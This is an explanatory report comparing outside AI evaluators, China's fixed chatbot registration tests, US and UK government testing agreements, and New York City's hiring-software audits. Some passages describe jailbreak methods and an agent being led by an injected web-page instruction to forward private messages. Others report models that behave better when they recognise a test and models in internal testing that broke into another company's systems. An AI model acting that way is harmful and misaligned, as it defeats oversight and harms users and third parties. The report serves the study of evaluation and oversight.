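# Independent evaluators and regulator-run tests in the oversight of AI

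## Fixed tests and outside evaluators as ways to check an AI developer

In an independent evaluation of AI, people who do not work for an AI company examine the company or one of its models. Such evaluation matters most for frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, because most of what outsiders know about the risks of those models comes from the companies themselves. A government that wants better information has two broad options. One is checklist testing, in which the government draws up a list of tests with pass marks and puts every model through it. The other is to rely on third-party evaluators, organisations that are neither the developer nor the regulator, and let them decide as they go what to examine more closely.

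The difficulty in either case is that the developer knows far more than anyone checking it. It holds the training data, the results of its internal tests, the records of what its models did when employees used them, and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Companies could publish much more of this than they do, but could not safely publish all of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives two reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026): some of the information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The security reason is harder to dismiss than the commercial one, which is convenient for a company to give. A full description of the safeguards that stop a model from helping with a biological weapon would also show people how to get round them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues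 (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that much of the material takes expert judgement to interpret, so publication alone would do little to inform most readers.

In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the overall conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment of that evidence. Roughly the same arrangement applies to any outside evaluator. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes a third party that reviews the sensitive internals and reports only its conclusion. Whether the public should accept this arrangement depends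 on who the third party is and what it could see.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. A private test set loses its value once the developer has seen it, because a model can learn the answers, and a published checklist has this weakness from the start.

### Who examines, and how

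Who examines an AI developer and how they examine it are separate choices. Some regulators follow a fixed checklist and others decide for themselves what to examine, and the same is true of independent experts.

| Examiner | Fixed list | Open investigation |
|---|---|---|
| The state | China's registration test for public chatbots | British and American government institutes probing models before release |
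| A private body | Underwriters Laboratories certifying a product against a set standard | METR looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring |
| The developer | A company running set benchmarks to see whether a model crosses a danger threshold | A company's own staff hunting for ways round its safeguards |

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, but their work on unreleased models is closer to research than to inspection against a checklist. Brundage and colleagues credit this work with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Underwriters Laboratories is private, and manufacturers choose to pay for its certification because buyers avoid products that lack it. Some arrangements combine state requirements with private auditing. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large frontier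 developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Under a fixed list of tests, every company faces the same checks, repeating them costs little, and a regulator has a clear pass or fail to enforce. But the list covers only what its drafters thought of, and a developer can prepare for it. In an open investigation, evaluators can follow up on surprises, but the result depends heavily on who the evaluators are, and two evaluators' reports may be hard to compare.

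### What an evaluator examines

People in the field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. Brundage and colleagues use "verify" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true (say, how much computing power a training run used) and "evaluate" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a model or an organisation. In an audit, which is more formal, a qualified party systematically examines records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. Frontier AI auditing in their full sense, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

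Most outside evaluation begins with a capability test, which measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw out its abilities. The evaluator sets tasks, such as breaking into a computer system or answering questions about a laboratory protocol for a pathogen, and compares the score with a danger threshold. Evaluators often want to test a version of the model with little safety training, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do.

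To test a model's safeguards, testers leave its protections switched on and try to get forbidden help out of it. They may keep pressing over a long conversation, for example, or write a chemical compound in an unusual notation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the large developers' own industry body, acknowledges that such testing often shows the safety training to be shallow, leaving the harmful capability accessible.

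Developers also write risk reports, which use test results to argue that a model is safe enough to use or release. An evaluator can review this argument as well as the model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A pass-or-fail result could not convey both findings. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

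The Forum acknowledges that documents describe how a system should work, which may differ from how it runs. The last step is therefore to inspect company practice, including whether the monitors cover all the places where staff use the models, who reads the alarms, and what happens next. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. They count this as the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer, meaning one in which a third-party evaluator's staff work inside the company for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and people.

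### How much the evaluator can see

Black-box access allows an evaluator only to send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights, its activations (intermediate numbers that it computes on its way to an answer) and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access falls between the two, and usage varies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the records around a model, such as logs and system instructions, but not the internals.

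The forensics paper also defines access by what an investigator can obtain, regardless of their role. Its typical white-box investigator is the developer, while an outside regulator who arrives after something has gone wrong is typically a black-box investigator. Legal authority over a company does not by itself give a regulator access to the model's internals.

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025. If such an evaluator finds no dangerous ability, they cannot easily tell whether the model lacks it or they never asked the right question. Access to the model's internals reduces this uncertainty, and Apollo Research (2026) considers it more necessary now that some models can recognise a test and behave better during it. Deeper access also carries risks. Even word probabilities can let an outsider work out parts of a model's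 architecture, and a version without refusals would be useful to a criminal.

Access also includes information and time. An evaluator who does not know what the company's own tests found may repeat those tests or fail to cover what they missed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Final-checkpoint testing comes with that kind of deadline. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, and final-checkpoint testing examines only the finished copy, shortly before release. By then the developer may have been using the model for some time to write code or run experiments, a practice called internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that some of the most severe risks arise during this earlier period. Its example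 is a July 2026 incident in which models being tested inside OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A check of the finished model would have come too late.

UK AISI, a government tester, similarly favours testing a model at intervals across its life: when it outperforms the previous best model, when the developer adds significant tools, and when outside research changes what users can get it to do.

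### What developers say outside assessment is for

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published the developers' own account of third-party assessment, which gives it three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation means checking the developer's work, for example by re-running a test whose result fell just short of a danger threshold, asking whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology, or tracing the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. Robustness means testing the same safety claims by methods the assessor chooses, including deliberate attacks. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks, as when biosecurity specialists design a test for it.

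The list is useful, but it reflects the developer's point of view. Supplementation is hardly oversight, since a biologist who helps a company design its tests is doing the company's work. The Forum also lets developers decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply to involve them, recommends giving them only the minimum information necessary, and puts regulatory compliance outside its scope. It acknowledges that few organisations can do the work and that technical standards are missing. Practice has since moved somewhat beyond this account. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's.

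### Whether the law should require it

Supporters of a legal requirement for continuous outside evaluators can point out that AI systems keep changing, so a sound finding may mislead within days or weeks. Voluntary schemes also put cooperative developers at a disadvantage, because they bear the cost of evaluation and risk embarrassing findings, while competitors that keep evaluators out avoid both. A developer that volunteers can later change its mind, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let it withdraw before the findings come out.

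The first objection to requiring AI developers to host outside evaluators is that too few people are qualified. If every frontier developer had to host evaluators at once, the few qualified organisations would have to pull staff off other testing and research, or weaker firms would fill the gap. Evaluators inside a company also see trade secrets, some of them by accident, and their notes can end up in court. For example, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. It is also unclear what a law should require. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and a law that fixed the details now could turn an immature practice into box-ticking. Most of these are reasons to avoid haste more than reasons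 to reject a requirement, though the shortage could last for years.

### Four questions to ask of any examiner

The answers to four questions largely determine how much an examiner's findings are worth, whether the examiner is a government laboratory, a bank supervisor or a nonprofit inside an AI company.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, proposes that evaluators have at least the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with an exception for customers' data. Few outside evaluators of AI have had close to that much access.

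To keep evaluators independent, the letter would rule out those that a frontier developer owns or governs, and those with other significant business with the company they examine. It also proposes that evaluators keep full editorial control, subject to a narrow and time-limited redaction process. The most likely threat to that control is a redaction right, the developer's contractual right to remove information from the public report. A slower danger is capture, in which evaluators drift towards the outlook of the people they examine, even though no one has censored them.

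An evaluator may be reluctant to criticise a developer that pays it. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding AI evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. That would ease the shortage of evaluators, but it also makes their independence from the developer's money a more pressing concern.

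The value of an evaluation also depends on what a regulator can do with the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in decisions about development. A regulator can act on a failed checklist the same day, even if the list measured the wrong thing. A long report by people who knew the company well may describe the danger far better, but the developer can carry on as before if the law attaches no consequence to the report or the regulator sees only a redacted version.

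## State-run tests in China, Britain and the United States

In China, a company must register a chatbot before offering it to the public, and registration centres on a test with fixed pass marks. Companies had registered 1,245 generative AI services by the end of October 2026, 133 of them in September and October, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In Britain and the United States, government experts test far fewer models, without a fixed list, and only when the developer agrees.

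### What China requires

The legal basis is a set of rules that took effect in August 2023, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if their service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This generally covers every public chatbot and image generator, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through registration in spring 2024. The lawyers' accounts sometimes conflict, and the procedure was already changing, but few better descriptions exist of how it works in practice.

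The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer can therefore use a model in-house for months without registering it, however capable the model is.

TC260, a standards committee, set out the pass marks in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), replaced that document in November 2025 and kept most of the numbers. Standards of this type are only recommendations in law, as Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, but companies can hardly ignore this one because they must give the regulator documents that follow it.

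Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the 2025 standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Some of the largest companies that take the test therefore helped to write it. This is common with technical standards, and the drafters presumably needed the companies' expertise. Still, a fixed list shifts discretion from the examiner to the people who write the list.

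### The risks, the questions and the pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks in five categories. The company must write a bank of test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
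| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to physical or mental health | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content in, for example, medical services | 20 |

The bank needs at least 2,000 questions. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the company decides what the other 870 are about. It also writes two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer even though they touch on delicate subjects, such as China's political system, its history, ethnicity or gender. The second of these banks prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

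The company then draws random samples and scores the model. It also checks its training data, and may not use any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
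| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot whose training data has already passed. Reviewers read its answers to 1,000 questions and find a listed risk in 80 of them, so it passes with a score of 92%. Software finds 95 bad answers in another 1,000, and the chatbot passes again with 90.5%. But it refuses only 282 of 300 questions that it should refuse. That is 94%, three refusals short of the minimum, and the chatbot fails because a model has to meet every mark. The company trains it to be more cautious, and it now refuses 291. However, it also refuses 18 of 300 harmless questions about Chinese history and customs, where the limit is 15, so it fails again. To pass,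 it must refuse no more than 15 of the harmless questions while still refusing at least 285 of those it should refuse.

A model can pass even if 100 of its 1,000 answers contain a listed risk, and the 90% mark applies to all the risks together. A bank of 2,000 questions might include just 20 about trade secrets, of which about 10 would turn up in a sample of 1,000. A model that disclosed a secret in all 10 would lose one percentage point. A model that refuses 94% of forbidden questions overall has roughly a one-in-four chance of reaching 95% in a sample of 300, and the standard sets no limit on new attempts.

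NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, reports that provincial regulators often demand better scores than the standard does. It advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of 97%. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, gave much larger figures of 20,000 to 70,000 questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should decline. These figures cannot all describe one requirement, so provinces may differ or the demands may have changed over time. Either way, a company that reads only the published standard does not know what it will have to show.

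### Who runs the tests

The company can run the first round itself or hire an outside agency, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially nobody had hired one. Under the 2024 document, an in-house report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the manager responsible for legal compliance. The report marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". A company that falls short can describe what it has done so far and how it plans to meet the requirement, so even here the result is less of a plain pass or fail than one would expect from the numbers.

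The company sends its report, test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for labelling data to the regulator's provincial office. It also creates test accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe an additional filing of the algorithm with the central office. Bit Wise's sources regarded the algorithm filing as largely a formality.

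It is less clear what the officials do with their accounts. Some of the lawyers said that provincial offices run their own tests, others said that they only forward the documents to Beijing, and a few said that the regulator uses outside agencies. All agreed that officials look mainly at content. A test account gives officials black-box access, meaning that they see what a customer sees. They could learn more under the Interim Measures, which require companies to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors who ask.

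Scholars have disagreed about whether the process amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang has written that, according to lawyers, many firms merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which makes registration a licence in practice. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's finding for public chatbots. A company cannot formally fail, but it cannot launch until officials are satisfied, and it may have to retrain its model and try again several times. Nobody outside the government knows how many services the test has stopped, because the regulator publishes only the successes. After launch, the regulator can issue warnings, order corrections, and suspend a service if the company refuses to comply or the case is serious.

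When a company changes a registered model, the company itself is mostly responsible for assessing the change. The standard requires a new in-house assessment after "important" updates but does not define "important", and an assessor checks that the records exist. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded a change to only one registered service. Companies revise their models much more often than that, so most revisions probably reach users without a new filing. Bit Wise heard that officials stay in touch with companies after launch, as they do with other online platforms, which may catch some problems.

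### The case for a checklist

The Chinese system can handle more services than expert investigation could. A regulator that receives more than 60 new services a month cannot send a team of specialists to each, and most probably do not warrant one. The company writes the questions and runs the first tests, so officials can concentrate on checking the results and trying the model themselves.

Fixed rules also protect the companies. A start-up and Alibaba face the same published pass marks, and a company whose model refuses 94% of forbidden questions knows how far short it falls. It does not have to persuade a panel of experts whose concerns may change from one model to the next. A written standard also gives officials less room to favour or punish particular companies, though this protection weakens if provincial offices add their own demands.

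The argument that state-run tests produce comparable results is weaker in China's case than in principle, because each company writes its own questions. A company that scores 92% may have used easier questions than one that scores 91%. A common question bank would solve this, but companies would soon learn the questions.

State-run tests also prevent developers from choosing their examiner. A developer that hires a private evaluator can pick one with a reputation for being easy to work with, while a government official will not lose a contract over a bad result. China's system has this advantage only in the round that the state runs, since in the earlier round the company tests itself or picks the agency. But the state's round decides whether the service can launch, and very few AI evaluators anywhere produce findings with that much effect.

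### What the list leaves out

China's fixed test covers the risks its drafters chose, which are mainly political and social. The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy or modify itself, write malware or help to create biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for any of these. Bit Wise points out that a draft of the national standard dropped the passage, and none of these dangers is among the final 31 risks. This doesn't make the test a failure, since its main purpose was to control what chatbots tell the public. But a pass is almost no evidence about the dangers that worry most evaluators of frontier models. The question banks measure what a model is willing to write, so a model with exceptional hacking skills could pass by declining to use them.

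Developers can also train models to pass the test. The standard itself suggests that they use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* relays a Wall Street Journal report on a "cottage industry" of agencies that prepare chatbots for the examination. Such training achieves the regulator's aim if it makes chatbots refuse the questions the regulator wants refused. But a model that has learned only the wording of those questions may still answer when a user phrases them differently.

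The standard's tests would not reveal this, because they do not require anyone to press the model or trick it into a forbidden answer. Bit Wise adds that Chinese chatbots withstand simple tricks better than the tests alone would suggest, since companies must also monitor what users type, and many services close a conversation after a refusal. The paperwork requirements are easier to evade. Several lawyers doubted that regulators could enforce the rules on the origin of training data, and one anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could conceal data that breaks the rules.

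The largest gap concerns agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks such as sending email or changing files. An agent might answer every question in the bank correctly and still obey an instruction hidden in a web page to forward its user's private messages, a failure that examiners can't detect by reading answers. The 2025 standard requires companies to watch for such "injection attacks", but the assessor checks for them by reviewing documents and logs rather than by attacking the system.

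A government could add tests of hacking or of agents to its list, but the drafters would first have to know what to test for and then agree on it. The 2024 document took 20 months to become a national standard in force, a long time in a field where developers release new models every few months.

### Testing by agreement

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no list of this kind. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce, and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

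The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. They allow government experts to evaluate models before and after release, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which gives these experts a large advantage over a Chinese official with a test account. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use information they could not bring to a company's office. The announcement does not mention access to model weights or the developers' internal records, and it sets no minimum time for a test.

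By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The announcement does not include the findings. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, reports that CAISI's reviews include deliberate attacks on models and attempts to bypass their safety systems. CAISI has said that its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. A question bank would probably not have revealed these, since the testers had to find weaknesses that no one had written down. But this is CAISI's own account, and the number of evaluations does not show how many serious problems the testers missed or how many a company left unfixed.

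Britain's AI Security Institute works in much the same way, with government researchers who choose their own methods and test by agreement. Microsoft has a parallel agreement with the institute, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The weakness of this arrangement is that testers who rely on a developer's cooperation cannot insist on more time than the developer offers, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less than a week. Some in the industry want reviews to stay short, including IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who has called for government reviews that last "a few days or a few weeks". That is little time for an investigation meant to follow up on surprises.

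Neither body can block a release under these agreements. The American agreements are meant to produce "voluntary product improvements", and a developer that dislikes a finding can release its model anyway or stop taking part. Several bills in Congress would give the government more power.

### Consequences and politics

Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Hatheway also doubts CAISI's independence, because CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and relies on the companies' consent. The objection is strong but goes a little too far, since a company that repairs a vulnerability after a government test has made its product safer, whether or not the law required the repair. However, voluntary testing cannot deal with a company that refuses to make the repair, which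 is when governments need oversight most.

The US government did stop a model in June 2026, but it used export controls. According to *Check Before Launch*, Sexton's (2026) memo for the think tank Third Way, a directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials, who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. No systematic comparison had shown Fable 5 to be more dangerous than its competitors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable, faced no such order. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had changed.

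Sexton asks whether the administration was inclined to punish Anthropic after the company's falling-out with the Department of War. The memo does not prove this, and a serious weakness in a powerful model could justify quick action. But outsiders could not tell whether the decision was about safety or politics, because the government had no published standard. The Chinese system is far more political in content, but it has an advantage here because a company can read most of what the state objects to before it builds a model. Carvao wants Congress to define which models and risks a review covers, set deadlines, and protect the process from political interference. Carvao warns that without such limits, a safety review can turn into a licensing regime.

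Those who favour state testers can reply that governments know things about threats that private evaluators do not. CAISI leads a taskforce on national security testing that had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the National Security Agency and ten of the Department of Energy's national laboratories among the taskforce's first members. To judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear or biological weapon is dangerous, an evaluator may need to know which steps are secret and which are already in textbooks. Sexton expects getting such information to be more cumbersome for private auditors. The government's advantage is greatest for weapons and cyberattacks, and smaller for questions such as whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, where a nonprofit's researchers may know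 as much as anyone in government. However, the public cannot check a conclusion that rests on classified evidence.

State testers also don't need money from companies, while METR, as Hatheway notes, receives computing credits from the AI companies it works with. But CAISI depends on Congress for its budget, which was $15 million when Sexton wrote. Sexton considers that too little to assess frontier models reliably and wants at least $100 million a year. More money would let CAISI hire more testers and spend longer on each model, but under the present agreements it would still need each developer's consent to begin testing.

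## New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to obtain a yearly independent audit of certain software they use to choose among job applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city also fixed in advance what the auditor must calculate, much as China fixes its question banks, so the law combines an outside examiner with checklist testing.

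### Which employers, and which auditors

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or a promotion. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an audit less than a year old, post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates ten business days' notice. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

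The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40% and an interview 60%, and never lets the score overrule the interviewer, the law does not apply. If the employer replaces the interview with two separate criteria worth 30% each, the law applies because the same software's score is now the heaviest factor.

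The employer makes this judgement itself, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge it. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about the law. Those who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

To count as independent, auditors must have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool. During the audit they may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or significant indirect financial interest in either. The rule does not count the auditor's fee as such an interest, and it does not require auditors to have a licence or training. Groves and colleagues heard that some employers had nonetheless assigned early audits to another of their own departments, which they called independent. Some auditors also sold advice to the companies they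 audited. Two interviewees pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients.

### The impact ratio

For a tool that passes or rejects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who pass. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio. If the software passes 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.75.

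Under the four-fifths rule, American employers and regulators usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 complies with it and can keep using the software, though other discrimination laws still apply.

The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and then for combinations such as Hispanic women, because a tool can look fair to women in general and to each ethnic group while treating one group of women badly. In the city's worked example, with 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. Seven of 17 got through, so their ratio was 0.789, and one more success would have raised it to about 0.90. Because such small numbers are unreliable, the rule lets auditors leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In this example,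 that would remove the only warning sign. The summary must still show the group's numbers and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups.

The calculation is cruder for tools that give scores. The auditor finds the median score of all applicants and compares the share of each group that scored above it. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. The ratio is still 1.0 if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten.

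The ratio also does not measure how well the software chooses. A program that picked many applicants at random would score close to 1.0 for every large group. A low ratio does not prove that a tool is unfair, since the groups may differ in skills that the job requires. One comment in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the method treats any difference between groups as bias. The audit also leaves out age, disability and religion.

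In the city's second worked example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, far below the conventional threshold. The rule does not require the auditor to ask what "culture fit" means or whether it is relevant to the job.

### What the auditors could see

An auditor can complete the required calculation from a table of applicants and results without examining the software. In that sense, the law requires even less than black-box access, which would let the auditor try out the tool. Some auditors did more than this minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. But an employer that only wants to comply has little reason to pay for a deeper examination.

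Even the table can be hard to get, because most employers lease their software, and the vendor holds much of the data but has no duties under the law. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that confidentiality agreements hindered them, and one said they had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that would give "stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names, which the rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women.

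### What 391 employers had published

Wright and colleagues looked for the audit results that employers were supposed to post. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. They checked what the students found, and the nonprofit Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

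| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents, but the study does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, or might use it in a way that falls outside the definition. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have posted the report where the students did not find it, or have chosen not to publish a finished audit. Only some of these employers are breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that the public can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

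The emails helped only a little. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Another had posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that it did not believe the law covered its software.

The published results looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that mark, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though they could not find out why. Employers had a motive to hide bad results, though none of this proves that they did. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could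 become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

The threat from federal regulators may have eased since then, though applicants can still sue. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on unequal outcomes contradicts the main law against job discrimination.

### What the city checked

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints and received few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports two in two years. A low number is to be expected, because rejected applicants seldom know whether software played a part, let alone how much weight the employer gave it.

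In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.

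Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and how companies had posted the results. The department could have found these faults by reading the documents closely. It had a workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

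All 32 companies had published an audit, and the department found them on lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. It was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply. The review does not show how many others should have published an audit but had not.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more. The first point is weak because a regulator that waits for complaints will see little evidence either way. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office and ask some employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations that the Comptroller's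 staff had found, so it remains unclear how many were real. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's office concluded that it did.

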